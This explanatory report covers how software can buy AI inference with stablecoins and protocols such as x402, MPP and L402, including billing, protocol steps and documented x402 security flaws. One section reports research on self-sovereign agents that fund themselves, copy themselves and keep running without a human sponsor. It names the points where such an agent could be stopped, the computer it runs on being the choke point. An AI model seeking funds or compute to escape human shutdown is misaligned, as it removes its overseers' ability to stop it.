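# Cryptocurrency and machine-to-machine payments for buying AI inference

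## What buying inference normally requires, and what changes when software pays

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as text, code or a label for an image. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell it through an API, an interface that programs use over the web, and charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one. Buyers have nearly always been registered customers with a payment card on file. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published x402, an open protocol that puts a payment in digital dollars inside an ordinary web request, so that a program can pay for a single answer when it requests one. Some sellers, including Venice, accept cryptocurrency for inference from buyers who have no account.

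Much of the interest in this comes from people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent uses inference at every step, so one that can pay for inference can cover part of its own running costs. This makes it a practical question whether software with its own money could keep buying inference without a human account holder. The question hardly arose when every buyer needed a credit card.

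### How people buy inference now

A developer who wants to call OpenAI's models from a program opens an account, confirms a phone number and creates an API key, a secret string that the program attaches to each request so that OpenAI knows which account to charge. Only the first key requires the phone check, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*.

New customers then pay in advance, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* gives the minimum credit purchase as $5. The buyer needs permission to manage the organisation's billing. The card must come from a bank in a country that OpenAI supports and cannot be prepaid, according to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* The cardholder's bank may also require a one-time code or an approval in its app before it allows the charge. Each API request then reduces the balance, and the API returns a billing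 error once the credit runs out.

Buying from Anthropic is similar. Anthropic asks new customers about their organisation and how they plan to use the models before it takes payment details, and only a user with an Admin or Billing role can buy credit, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Mainly larger customers still get monthly bills. OpenAI invoices its enterprise clients after each month ends, and Anthropic does the same for organisations that arrange it with its sales team.

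The account also comes with a contract. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, the customer must give accurate account details and is responsible for everything that happens under the account, including what other people do through an application the customer has built. Customers may not buy, sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, and can do so without notice in a serious enough emergency.

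None of this proves the buyer's identity. OpenAI does not ask for such proof for most uses, but it does for certain products and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, one for people and one for businesses. A person photographs a physical government ID, may also have to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents. Even without these checks, the seller has someone to bill, warn or cut off, and the bank that issued the card has done its own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that the law requires of banks and some other businesses.

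### Why a one-cent purchase does not suit a card

Stripe, a large payment processor, charges sellers a standard fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents for each online card payment, according to Kriss and Aebischer's *Stripe Fees*. On a one-cent model call, the seller would owe slightly more than 30 cents, and the price would have to reach about 31 cents before the seller kept anything. The fee is 44.5 cents, or roughly 9%, on OpenAI's minimum purchase of $5, and 3.2% on a $100 purchase. A seller of OpenAI's size may well pay less than the list price, but any fixed fee of roughly this size rules out charging a card for each call.

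Payments through x402 are far below that line. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million of them in 30 days on Base, a low-fee blockchain network that Coinbase started. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about five and a half cents each. If the sellers had taken the same payments by card at Stripe's list price, the fixed fees alone would have cost them about $3.5 million.

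Card payments are also slow and reversible. According to Jin and colleagues, the money usually takes one to three business days to arrive. *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), the Coinbase paper that set out the protocol, says a buyer can have a card payment reversed for up to 120 days. A seller of inference uses up the computing time within seconds and cannot take the answer back if the payment is reversed.

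Prepaid credit deals with most of this. A $10 charge incurs one fixed fee, and the seller then records thousands of small deductions in its own books at almost no cost. The internet company Cloudflare bills afterwards instead. In a trial service that charges AI crawlers for reading web pages, it adds up the day's small charges and bills a card or bank account once, as Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. Both methods depend on a running tab tied to a customer's account. Without an account, each payment must be processed separately, and the 30-cent fixed fee matters again.

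Fees were only one obstacle to tiny online payments. The web's designers reserved an error code for such payments (402, "Payment Required"), and cryptocurrency later made small transfers cheaper, but hardly anyone used them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, attributes this to the effort of deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. Software reduces that effort because its owner can set a spending rule once and the program can apply it thousands of times a day.

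### Money that a key controls

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers. Many independent computers each keep a copy and follow the same rules for adding to it, so no bank has to maintain it. Funds on the ledger sit at addresses, which are strings of characters with no names attached. A wallet consists of a pair of cryptographic keys that control the funds at an address, and the software that uses them. One of the two, the private key, is a secret number that signs transfers, and anyone who can use it can spend the funds. In Bitcoin, according to Allen and colleagues, owning a coin simply means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the blockchain.

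Bitcoin's price changes too much for sellers to list prices in it, so machine-to-machine payments mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The issuer usually keeps reserves to maintain that value. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

Suppose a program can use the private key of a wallet that holds 5 USDC, and a seller charges 0.01 USDC for a call to a model. The program signs a short message authorizing a transfer of 0.01 USDC from its address to the seller's. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough, then add the transfer to the ledger. This settles the payment, and no card company can reverse it. The ledger's rules don't require anyone to check who or what is using the key.

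Adding a transfer to the ledger incurs a transaction fee, called gas, which varies enormously. In their comparison of payment methods, Reppel and colleagues list $1 to $5 for a transfer on Ethereum's main network and less than a hundredth of a cent on Base. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025), published the same day, puts the fee on networks like Base at one cent. Both figures for Base come from Coinbase. The difference is trivial for someone buying $10 of credit, but on a one-cent call the fee could be either negligible or as large as the price itself.

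Circle treats gas fees as an obstacle to payments below a cent. It offers sellers one service that pays the gas fee on each transfer for them, and another that collects signed payments and settles them in bulk, with one fee for the batch. In both cases the fee still exists, but an intermediary absorbs it or spreads it across many payments.

### Four things "no human" can mean

Reppel and his co-authors want agents to work "without human intervention", and much of the writing on agent payments uses some phrase like it. It can mean any of the following:

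- No registered account. The seller keeps no customer record and sends the answer to whoever paid.
- No identified person. Neither the seller nor anyone else who handles the money can put a name to the buyer.
- No person approving each payment. The software pays by itself, within whatever limits somebody set.
- No person who owns or funds the software. Nobody supplies its money or has the final say over it.

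Payment without human approval is already routine and doesn't require cryptocurrency. OpenAI's billing setup turns on automatic reloading by default. When the balance falls below a threshold, OpenAI charges the card again, up to a monthly limit if the customer has set one. Some definitions of an autonomous agent require little more than this. *SoK* (2026), a study of the security of AI agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as a system that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions with outside systems, and does not need a human to approve each one. The credentials may belong to an ordinary account. Allen, Anchuri and their co-authors prefer to call this automation, because a wallet lets an agent transact without waiting for a person, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch it off.

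Conversely, a person can still approve every payment when a purchase requires no account. In Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents, the developer chooses whether an x402 payment goes through at once or waits for a person to confirm it.

Suppose a developer buys 50 USDC at an exchange that checks her passport. She moves it to a wallet whose key her program can use, and the program buys inference at a cent a call from a seller that keeps no accounts. The money covers 5,000 calls, and nobody approves any of them. But the exchange has her name and a record of where it sent the coins. Now suppose she dies. The program keeps paying, because nothing on a blockchain changes when a wallet's owner dies. Her heirs may legally own the coins but be unable to move them without the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an imagined future in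 which agents outlast the people who answered for them. In the developer's case, the software has lost its owner and its source of funds, but the exchange can still identify her as the person who funded it.

### The argument for software that keeps buying

People who welcome AI agents with money and people who fear them largely agree that money would make the agents less dependent on humans. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based foundation for such agents, presents financial autonomy as what frees them from depending on human sponsors. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) sees a danger instead, arguing that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an agent able to acquire it can, for practical purposes, acquire resources such as computing power. On that view, mere access to cryptocurrency should count as a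 "dangerous capability", the term AI safety researchers use for abilities that suggest a capacity for great harm.

The fullest statement of how this might work is that of Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They have in mind an AI system that obtains and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor, and they consider it a near-term possibility. Their case also covers agents that copy and modify themselves. For the narrower matter of buying inference, the argument needs five premises:

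1. Software can control money.
2. Someone will sell inference to a payer with no account.
3. Money keeps arriving.
4. The software has somewhere to run.
5. Nobody on the payment path stops it.

If all five hold, software with its own funds can keep buying inference without a human account holder. If any one fails, the buying eventually stops, and how soon depends on which one it is.

Qu and colleagues base the claim about control on how wallets work. Whoever holds the key can spend the funds, and no bank has to match the key to a verified identity. They name OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, as evidence of willing sellers. But a service that accepts cryptocurrency may still require an account, and the premise depends on a seller that accepts cryptocurrency without requiring one.

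Money can arrive from several directions. An owner can top up the wallet, a stranger can donate, or the agent can earn. Only an agent whose earnings cover its costs is self-funding, and Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, say a week. The costs over the same week are inference, other tools and services, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that falls short can draw on its balance for a time. Even an empty wallet need not be final, since anyone who sends it money can set the agent going again, decades later if the blockchain is still running, as Hu and Fangting observe.

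An agent that buys inference also needs a computer to run its own code. The seller supplies the model's output, but the agent's program sends the requests, stores the results and uses the private key. Qu and colleagues call this need for a computer the choke point for an agent that already covers its costs. Whoever shuts down the machine, or closes the account that rents it, can stop the agent regardless of how much money it has.

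The blockchain's own rules provide no way to disable a wallet, which is why Qu and colleagues regard wallets as necessary for an agent of this kind. But a stablecoin payment for inference also involves the token's issuer, often a service that checks the payment and submits it for the seller, and the seller, who can decline to answer. The argument requires all of these parties to let the payment through.

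## Payment inside a web request: x402 and the alternatives

In HTTP, the protocol that programs use to request things over the web, every reply from a server carries a three-digit code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page the server can't find. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but HTTP never set out how a server should state its price or how the other program should pay. Most versions of the specification just mark the code "reserved for future use", as Osuntokun noted in *LSAT* (2020).

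x402 and its closest rivals all build on that idle code. They differ in the kind of money they carry and in who needs an account with whom, so the choice between them affects whether a program can buy inference from a seller that has no record of it.

### From a reserved code to a foundation

*LSAT* was itself an attempt to use the code. Lightning Labs, a company that develops Bitcoin software, published it in March 2020 as a draft standard for paid APIs that don't require a login or email address. Buyers pay over Lightning, a network on top of Bitcoin for small payments. Lightning Labs was already using LSAT in one of its services, and later renamed the standard L402.

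Coinbase's x402 followed in May 2025, using stablecoins instead of bitcoin. Its developers released a second version after about six months of real payments, according to x402's launch notes.

Coinbase has since given up sole control of the protocol. It announced an x402 Foundation with Cloudflare in September 2025 (Genfinity, 2026). On April 2, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, said it would take in the foundation and the protocol, and named 22 supporters (Linux Foundation, 2026). The x402 Foundation began operating on July 14 with 40 members (Linux Foundation, 2026). The 17 members in its top tier include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Circle, Amazon Web Services and Google. Microsoft was among the April supporters but is not on the July list, and neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Members commit to developing the standard together,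 which is a much smaller step than selling through it.

The technical steering committee has three members, one each from Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe, according to API Evangelist, a site about web interfaces. Stripe has a seat even though it launched its own rival protocol two weeks before the April announcement.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a program wants a language model to label a document, and the seller charges one cent. x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, and the *x402 Specification v2* set out the sequence:

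1. The program sends the document in an ordinary web request, with no payment attached.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of the ways to pay. Each entry gives an amount, a token, a blockchain network, the seller's address and a time limit. In the specification's example the amount is 10000, which means 0.01 USDC because USDC has six decimal places, and the time limit is 60 seconds.
3. The program picks an entry it can pay and signs an authorization with its private key.
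4. It sends the same request again, this time with the signed authorization in a header, a labeled line at the top of a web message.
5. The server checks the authorization, or asks a facilitator to. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, that the payer has enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the authorization is still in date and that its details match what the seller asked for. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. No money has moved yet.
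6. If everything passes, the server runs the model.
7. The server or the facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. This is the settlement.
8. The server sends the answer, together with a receipt that identifies the transfer on the blockchain.

The whole exchange takes seconds, according to Base's documentation. If settlement fails, the program gets another 402 instead of its answer. By then the seller has already used the computing time without being paid, which is one of several ways payment and delivery can fail to match.

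The program never gives a name, an email address or a card number. The x402 specification lets a seller add a sign-in step, for example to offer verified users a discount, but the seller can get paid without requiring an account.

A program also has to find sellers. The specification includes a catalog called the Bazaar, where software can look up paid services, their prices and the tokens they accept. A developer therefore doesn't have to pick every seller in advance, and a program can search for another seller if its usual one shuts down.

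### What the program signs

The authorization in the third step contains six items:

- the payer's address
- the payee's address
- the amount
- the time from which the transfer is valid
- the time at which it expires
- a nonce, which is a random number that makes each authorization unique

In the specification's example, the authorization is valid for 65 seconds. It contains no description of what the money is for. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of x402, counts that omission as a flaw in the protocol.

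The format is older than x402. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), often called EIP-3009, proposed it as a standard for tokens on Ethereum and similar networks. It lets a program spend USDC even if its wallet holds nothing else. Normally, the holder of a token on these networks submits the transfer and pays the gas fee in the network's own coin, such as ether.

Under EIP-3009, the token holder only signs an authorization. Anyone can then submit it to the token's contract, the blockchain program that tracks balances, and whoever submits it pays the gas. The contract checks that the payer signed the authorization, that it is in date and that its nonce is unused. It then moves the money and marks the nonce as used, so the same authorization fails if submitted again.

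The party that submits the transfer can't redirect it or raise the amount, because any change to the six items invalidates the signature. The signature also covers the token contract and the network, so nobody can reuse an authorization for Base on another chain. The submitter can still lose the authorization or delay submitting it, but the expiry time limits how late the transfer can happen.

The nonces are random because sequential ones can make payments fail when someone sends several at once. If a wallet signs payments numbered 3, 4 and 5 and the network processes 4 first, payment 4 fails. Kim and his co-authors had ordinary wallet users in mind, but random nonces also suit an agent that sends twenty requests to a model in parallel and can let the payments settle in any order.

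The proposal is still a draft after six years. That hasn't mattered much in practice because USDC supports it, and USDC makes up 98.8% of the dollar volume of x402 payments on Ethereum-type networks, according to Ling and colleagues. Solana, the other main network for x402, has its own transfer format, in which the buyer also authorizes the transfer and the facilitator pays the fee.

All of x402's working payment methods run on blockchains, but the specification doesn't require cryptocurrency. It also allows ordinary currencies and suggests labels for American and European bank-transfer networks.

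### What the facilitator does

A seller can check signatures and submit transfers with its own software. The x402 documentation recommends using a facilitator instead, because the seller then needs neither a blockchain connection nor its own code to verify payments. The facilitator relays the buyer's authorization, and the token contract moves the funds directly from the buyer's address to the seller's, so the facilitator never holds the money.

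Coinbase runs one of these services. According to Coinbase's *Facilitator*, it pays the gas, handles 1,000 transactions a month for free and charges a tenth of a cent for each additional one. The fee is 10% of a one-cent call and about 2% of an average x402 payment on Base.

The seller chooses the facilitator, and the buyer needs no contract with it. The facilitator can still refuse a buyer. Coinbase's facilitator, for example, declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses.

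### Paying for an answer of unknown length

The one-cent example assumed x402's "exact" scheme, in which the seller sets a fixed price and the buyer authorizes it. This works for a weather report or a database lookup. Inference is harder to price because sellers charge by the text token, and nobody knows how many tokens the model will produce until it stops.

*Per-inference billing for AI APIs*, from the developers of Polygon, another blockchain network, argues against flat prices because the cost of an answer depends on its length. If a model costs $10 per million text tokens of output, an answer of 200 tokens costs a fifth of a cent and one of 4,000 costs four cents. At a flat price of two cents, the buyer of the short answer pays ten times its cost, and the seller loses two cents on the long one.

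Polygon recommends the "upto" scheme, in which the buyer authorizes a maximum, the server runs the model and counts the usage, and the facilitator settles the actual cost. In Polygon's example, the maximum is five cents for an answer of up to 4,096 text tokens. With that maximum, the two answers above would cost a fifth of a cent and four cents.

EIP-3009 can't do this, because the buyer signs the exact amount. Polygon's version instead uses Permit2, a contract that can transfer any amount up to a limit the buyer has signed.

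The scheme protects the buyer against a bill above the ceiling, but below it the buyer has to accept the seller's token count. This is a real limitation with models that generate tokens the buyer never sees, such as the hidden reasoning before an answer. The buyer's wallet may also need enough to cover the ceiling before the model starts, so a program with three cents left could be unable to make a call that would have cost one cent.

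Vendors define "upto" differently. In *Payment Schemes*, part of x402's official documentation, one authorization covers one request. In *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, Verges describes a version from thirdweb, a maker of blockchain development tools, in which a user authorizes $1 once and an application then makes a hundred one-cent charges. This requires fewer signatures but gives the seller standing permission to collect up to $1.

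Either way, each charge is a separate transfer on the blockchain. At Coinbase's price, the facilitator's fee would be half the cost of the 200-token answer. A third x402 scheme, "batch-settlement", avoids this by using a prepaid deposit.

x402's *Batch Settlement* explains how it works. The buyer puts money into an escrow contract on the blockchain, by default five times the maximum price of one request. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for the running total. After three one-cent calls, the seller has vouchers for one, two and three cents, and only needs to redeem the last. The server can check a voucher without waiting for the blockchain, and can redeem vouchers from many buyers in one transaction. For work of uncertain cost, the price of each request again acts as a ceiling.

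A buyer who stops using the service can get the rest of the deposit back. If the seller doesn't cooperate, the buyer can withdraw it after a delay, which the documentation's sample code sets at one day. The delay gives the seller time to redeem outstanding vouchers. The arrangement resembles prepaid credit at OpenAI, except that a contract holds the money and the buyer hasn't registered. The drawback is that each deposit covers only one seller, so an agent that buys from ten sellers needs ten deposits.

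Allen and colleagues at Cloudflare have proposed a "deferred" scheme in which the program signs a promise to pay instead of paying immediately. The server delivers at once and bills for the total later, by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The handshake doesn't use a blockchain. The scheme handles variable prices easily because the seller knows the cost by the time it sends the bill. But the server has to match each signature to an account and verify the client's identity, so the scheme again requires an account holder.

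For inference without an account, "upto" suits an occasional call to an unfamiliar seller. An agent that sends thousands of requests to the same model would do better with batch settlement, where the deposit is small and the settlement cost per call falls as the number of calls grows.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a startup that runs a blockchain for stablecoin payments, published a rival to x402, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), on March 18, 2026. Visa also contributed to MPP, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing to become the default for payments between machines.

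The basic exchange is nearly identical. The server answers a request with a 402 and a price, and the program authorizes a payment and tries again. One difference is that MPP puts the payment details in the headers that HTTP already uses for logging in. MPP has been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, but it is still far from becoming a standard. According to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*, it went in as an individual draft. The September 2026 version, the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), expires in March 2027 unless renewed.

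The bigger difference is that MPP supports payment by card, stablecoin and Lightning. Separate documents define how each method works within the same exchange of messages. The range of options makes MPP attractive to a seller that wants customers with and without cryptocurrency, but each option has very different consequences for the buyer.

Card payments use a Shared Payment Token, Stripe's name for a credential that stands in for the card. Stripe's *MPP* lists a minimum of 50 cents for these payments and one cent for stablecoin payments. The 50-cent minimum rules out cards for single model calls. A card also needs a cardholder. In Stripe's instructions for testing card payments, the credential comes from an account with Link, Stripe's service for saved payment details.

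With stablecoins, the buyer needs only a wallet. MPP can charge for each request separately, but its "sessions" are more useful for inference. They work much like x402's batch settlement. The program deposits money on the blockchain, signs vouchers as it uses the service and gets back what it doesn't spend. Tempo says a session takes two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it, whether the program signs ten vouchers or 10,000.

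According to MPP's documentation, sellers can check vouchers quickly enough to bill for individual text tokens. Tempo's demonstration does something similar, with the program signing vouchers while the model's answer streams in. Neither side has to trust the other for more than a small part of the answer, because the program can stop paying if the text is useless and the seller can stop generating if the vouchers stop. Stripe's *Machine payments* allows charges of less than a cent within a session, but the session as a whole has to settle for at least one cent.

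Dune, a company that sells blockchain data, already accepts MPP sessions from programs with no user account, API key or credit card. Sellers who go through Stripe, however, have to create a Stripe profile. Stripe converts the stablecoins it receives for them and credits their balance. It can also pay the buyer's gas fees on Tempo's network, much as Coinbase's facilitator does.

An MPP session over Lightning looks similar from the buyer's side but requires more trust in the seller. In MPP's *Lightning session*, the program pays a deposit up front, and the server keeps a running balance and returns the remainder at the end. No escrow contract holds the deposit, so the program depends on the seller to refund what it hasn't spent.

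### L402 and the access pass

L402 takes a different approach from x402. The buyer pays first, and the payment produces a pass that opens the service.

When a program requests something, the server replies with a 402, a Lightning invoice and a pass that doesn't work yet. To activate it, the program needs a secret number called the preimage, which it learns only by paying the invoice. The two are linked by a one-way calculation:

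payment hash = SHA-256(preimage)

SHA-256 is a standard function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The invoice and the pass both contain the hash. Once the program has paid, it sends the pass and the preimage to the server, which hashes the preimage and checks that the result matches the hash in the pass. The server doesn't have to look the payment up in a database, contact a facilitator or know who paid, according to Lightning Labs' *L402*.

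The pass works like an API key, except that the program bought it instead of registering for it. The seller can limit the pass, for example to one day or to certain services. Anyone who holds the pass and its preimage can use them, so an agent can give them to another agent. It can restrict the pass first so that the recipient gets only part of the access.

The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Lightning Labs now promotes L402 for AI agents. L402 has two weaknesses for a program buying inference. The invoice sets the amount before the model runs, so a seller has to charge a flat price or sell credit in advance. Payment is also in bitcoin, whose price is unstable. But L402 needs neither a facilitator nor a stablecoin issuer, two of the parties that can stop an x402 payment.

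### Whether the user agreed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and Stripe often appear alongside x402, but they deal with a different problem. They are for agents that shop on someone's behalf. If an agent orders a $300 drill with its user's card, the shop and the card company need evidence that the user wanted it, or the user could dispute the charge.

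AP2 uses a mandate, a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. ACP lets a shopper confirm an order inside an assistant such as ChatGPT, which passes the shop a payment credential limited to that purchase. In both, a person authorizes the purchase, and much of the design exists to prove that they did.

x402 has no such step. A valid signature proves that someone or something could use the private key, and that is all the seller learns about permission. For a one-cent answer this is usually enough. The transfer is final, so the seller doesn't need evidence to fight a dispute, and the buyer has only a cent at stake.

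The two kinds of protocol can work together. Google's AP2 supports stablecoins as well as cards, and DeFiPrime's *Stripe's MPP vs. x402* cites a Coinbase description of x402 working inside AP2, including a demonstration in which an agent finds, researches and buys products. AP2 would then carry the user's permission and x402 would carry the payment. An agent with no owner could use x402, but it would have no user to sign a mandate. If inference sellers came to require mandates, such an agent could not buy from them even if it had enough money.

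### Who needs an account

The table covers only what each protocol or payment service requires, and individual sellers can ask for more. A wallet doesn't count as an account, because nobody has to register to create one.

| Protocol and payment method | Account the buyer needs | Account the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| x402, "exact" or "upto" | None | None, unless the seller uses a commercial facilitator such as Coinbase's |
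| x402, "batch-settlement" | None, but the buyer makes a deposit in escrow | Same as above |
| x402, "deferred" (Cloudflare's proposal) | One that the server can match to the program's signature and bill | One with a bank or card processor, if the buyer pays that way |
| MPP with stablecoins | None | A Stripe profile, if the seller uses Stripe |
| MPP with cards | A card account, plus a service such as Link that issues the payment credential | A Stripe profile |
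| MPP over Lightning | None | None |
| L402 | None | None |
| AP2 | A card account if the user pays by card; with stablecoins, a wallet and the user's mandate | Depends on the payment method |
| ACP | A card or other payment account in the shopper's name | One with a payment processor such as Stripe |

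## Where payment and delivery of inference can come apart

A language model can start sending its answer almost as soon as a request arrives, but the payment takes longer to settle. In tests by Ling and colleagues on Arbitrum, a low-fee blockchain network, the median settlement took 1.1 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 2.3 seconds. Until the payment settles, the seller has a signed authorization but no money, and it bears the cost of running the model even if the payment never arrives.

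When a customer pays by card, the card issuer sets aside part of the customer's credit and guarantees the shop its money for a limited period. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, point out that x402 has no such guarantee, so a buyer can pass verification and still spend the money elsewhere before the transfer goes through.

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a seller who runs the model before being paid may never get the money, and a buyer who pays first may never get an answer. In x402, the seller usually delivers the answer only after payment settles, so an unpaid seller can at least withhold it.

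That protection disappears when the seller streams the text while the model generates it. With "upto", the seller can't avoid this by collecting the exact amount first. thirdweb's *Server Side*, a guide for sellers, recommends "upto" for AI services and tells sellers to verify the maximum, do the work and then settle. A seller who streams during the work has delivered the whole answer before trying to collect payment.

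### Five guarantees

Two security analyses of x402 first appeared in May 2026. The one by Ling and colleagues starts from five guarantees that a sound payment system should provide:

- Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller.
- The payment covers the agreed price.
- A payment buys only the item the buyer signed for.
- An authorization works once, however many requests carry it.
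- Costly work starts only after the payment has settled or the money is locked.

They found five classes of flaw and traced each to one of three layers. A protocol flaw affects everyone who follows the x402 specification. A software kit flaw is in the ready-made code that sellers install, and can be fixed without changing the specification. A deployment flaw comes from how a seller sets up its service.

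| Flaw | Guarantee that fails | Layer | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-resource substitution | A payment buys only the item the buyer signed for | Protocol | Include the full request in what the buyer signs |
| Duplicate settlement | An authorization works once | Software kit | Reserve the authorization before the work starts |
| Allowance overdraft | The payment covers the price, and costly work waits for secure money | Protocol | Lock the maximum price before the model runs |
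| Denial of settlement | Every delivery has a confirmed payment, and costly work waits for secure money | Deployment | Refuse new requests when the settlement service is full |
| Hidden-compute pricing | The payment covers the price, and costly work waits for secure money | Deployment | Cap the hidden work and charge for it, which limits the loss but can't remove it |

The buyer's signature doesn't cover what the payment is for, so a payment for one of a seller's one-cent models can be used to access another one-cent model. The seller still receives one cent, but loses money if the second model costs more to run. This worked in all 100 of the team's trials, and none of Coinbase's four official software kits properly checked for it.

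Duplicate settlement was much rarer. Acting as the seller, Ling and colleagues ran 50 rounds of simultaneous requests through Coinbase's facilitator. In three rounds, the seller delivered two answers for one payment.

The largest losses came from the "upto" payment scheme. The team tested thirdweb's AI inference service, which checked that each buyer could pay a small minimum but didn't reserve the money. In the overdraft test, the service delivered 4.7 cents' worth of text and collected a tenth of a cent, so 98% went unpaid. In another test, it accepted requests faster than its facilitator would settle them, and 87% went unpaid. In some variants of both tests, all of it went unpaid. The researchers kept the sums tiny, but a busy seller with the same setup could lose the same share of its revenue.

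The team reported these flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to thirdweb in January 2026.

### How exposed sellers are

In June 2026, Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalog of x402 services, which listed 915 sellers. Of these, 99.6% offered only the "exact" scheme, whose signature doesn't specify the item being bought. On 38% of the websites, at least two items had the same price, which is necessary for one to be substituted for the other. Only eight sellers offered the "upto" scheme, in 39 listings. The team confirmed that 16 of those listings were live, mostly from one seller of AI inference. These are counts of vulnerable setups and don't show that anyone has exploited them.

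Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions, and every one broke at least one of eight security rules. Fourteen didn't properly recheck a payment just before submitting it. The researchers confirmed that two of them let a buyer get service without paying. Both teams also found that Coinbase's kit for Flask, a Python web framework, could release content without a completed payment. Coinbase and two other facilitators confirmed six of the vulnerabilities Wang and colleagues reported, and had fixed some by February 2026.

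Blockchain records are a poor measure of how much inference has gone unpaid. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of settlement attempts on Base failed in late 2025, while Ling and colleagues later put the failure rate at about 0.02%. Over half of the failures in the earlier data involved an authorization that the buyer had already used or canceled, and just 57 addresses submitted all of those. The cause could be abuse or badly written software retrying old payments. Neither rate includes answers for which the seller never submitted a payment.

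### When the buyer pays and gets nothing

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, the other May analysis, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) also found that none of the three software kits they examined ties a payment to a particular item. In their worst round on one live test service, reusing a single payment produced 248 answers, while Ling and colleagues never got more than two. That figure shows how badly a seller can get this wrong, not what usually happens. In the team's own test setup, keeping a record of used payments stopped the duplicates completely.

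Their paper also covers losses to buyers, which matter more for a program that buys its own inference. If a stranger sees a signed authorization and submits it before the facilitator does, the money still goes to the seller, but the facilitator's attempt fails and the seller treats the request as unpaid. The researchers confirmed this on a live test service, where the buyer paid and got another 402 ("payment required") response. They propose including the facilitator's identity in what the buyer signs and having the payment contract reject submissions from anyone else.

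The buyer has proof of payment on the blockchain, but the protocol leaves refunds to the seller. A program without an account may have nobody to complain to. Its main protection is that it has only a cent or so at stake.

Buyers can also lose money by choosing a bad seller. When a listing with a carefully written description was added to a simulated catalog, three language models picked it about 70% of the time.

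A seller can still lose a payment because a blockchain occasionally drops its most recent blocks. Each block added after the payment makes this less likely, so sellers can reduce the risk by waiting. Li, Wang and Wang recommend waiting for at least three blocks on Base for purchases under $1 and at least 12 for those over $10. In their simulations, the median wait was six seconds for three blocks and 25 seconds for 12. Their risk estimates assume that blocks disappear up to 5% of the time, though they saw none disappear on the public test network. A seller charging one cent for inference could reasonably accept the risk rather than wait six seconds.

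### Why hidden reasoning has no fair price

A seller that fixes all of this and collects every payment can still lose money on models with hidden reasoning. The seller pays for the hidden tokens, and their number can vary greatly between identical answers.

Ling and colleagues prove that a seller who sets prices from the visible answer alone can't avoid this problem. Call the price P. Let C_min be the lowest cost of producing a given answer and C_max the highest. An honest buyer whose answer was cheap to produce pays P / C_min times its cost. A buyer who deliberately drives up the hidden work gets C_max / P times what they paid for. Multiplying the two cancels the price:

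(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min ≥ 1 + Θ

Θ is the highest ratio of hidden to visible text tokens that a request can produce. The product doesn't depend on P, so lowering one factor raises the other. The best compromise makes the two factors equal, and each is then at least √(1+Θ).

The 200-token answer in the earlier example costs the seller 0.2 cents without hidden reasoning. If a request can produce eight hidden tokens for each visible one, Θ is 8, and the same answer can cost the seller 1.8 cents.

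| Price of the answer | What the honest buyer pays, relative to cost | Highest cost to the seller, relative to price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | 1 times | 9 times |
| 0.6 cents | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1.8 cents | 9 times | 1 time |

The middle price is the compromise, since √(1+8) = 3. Counting the visible tokens more accurately doesn't help, because the count is the same in every case.

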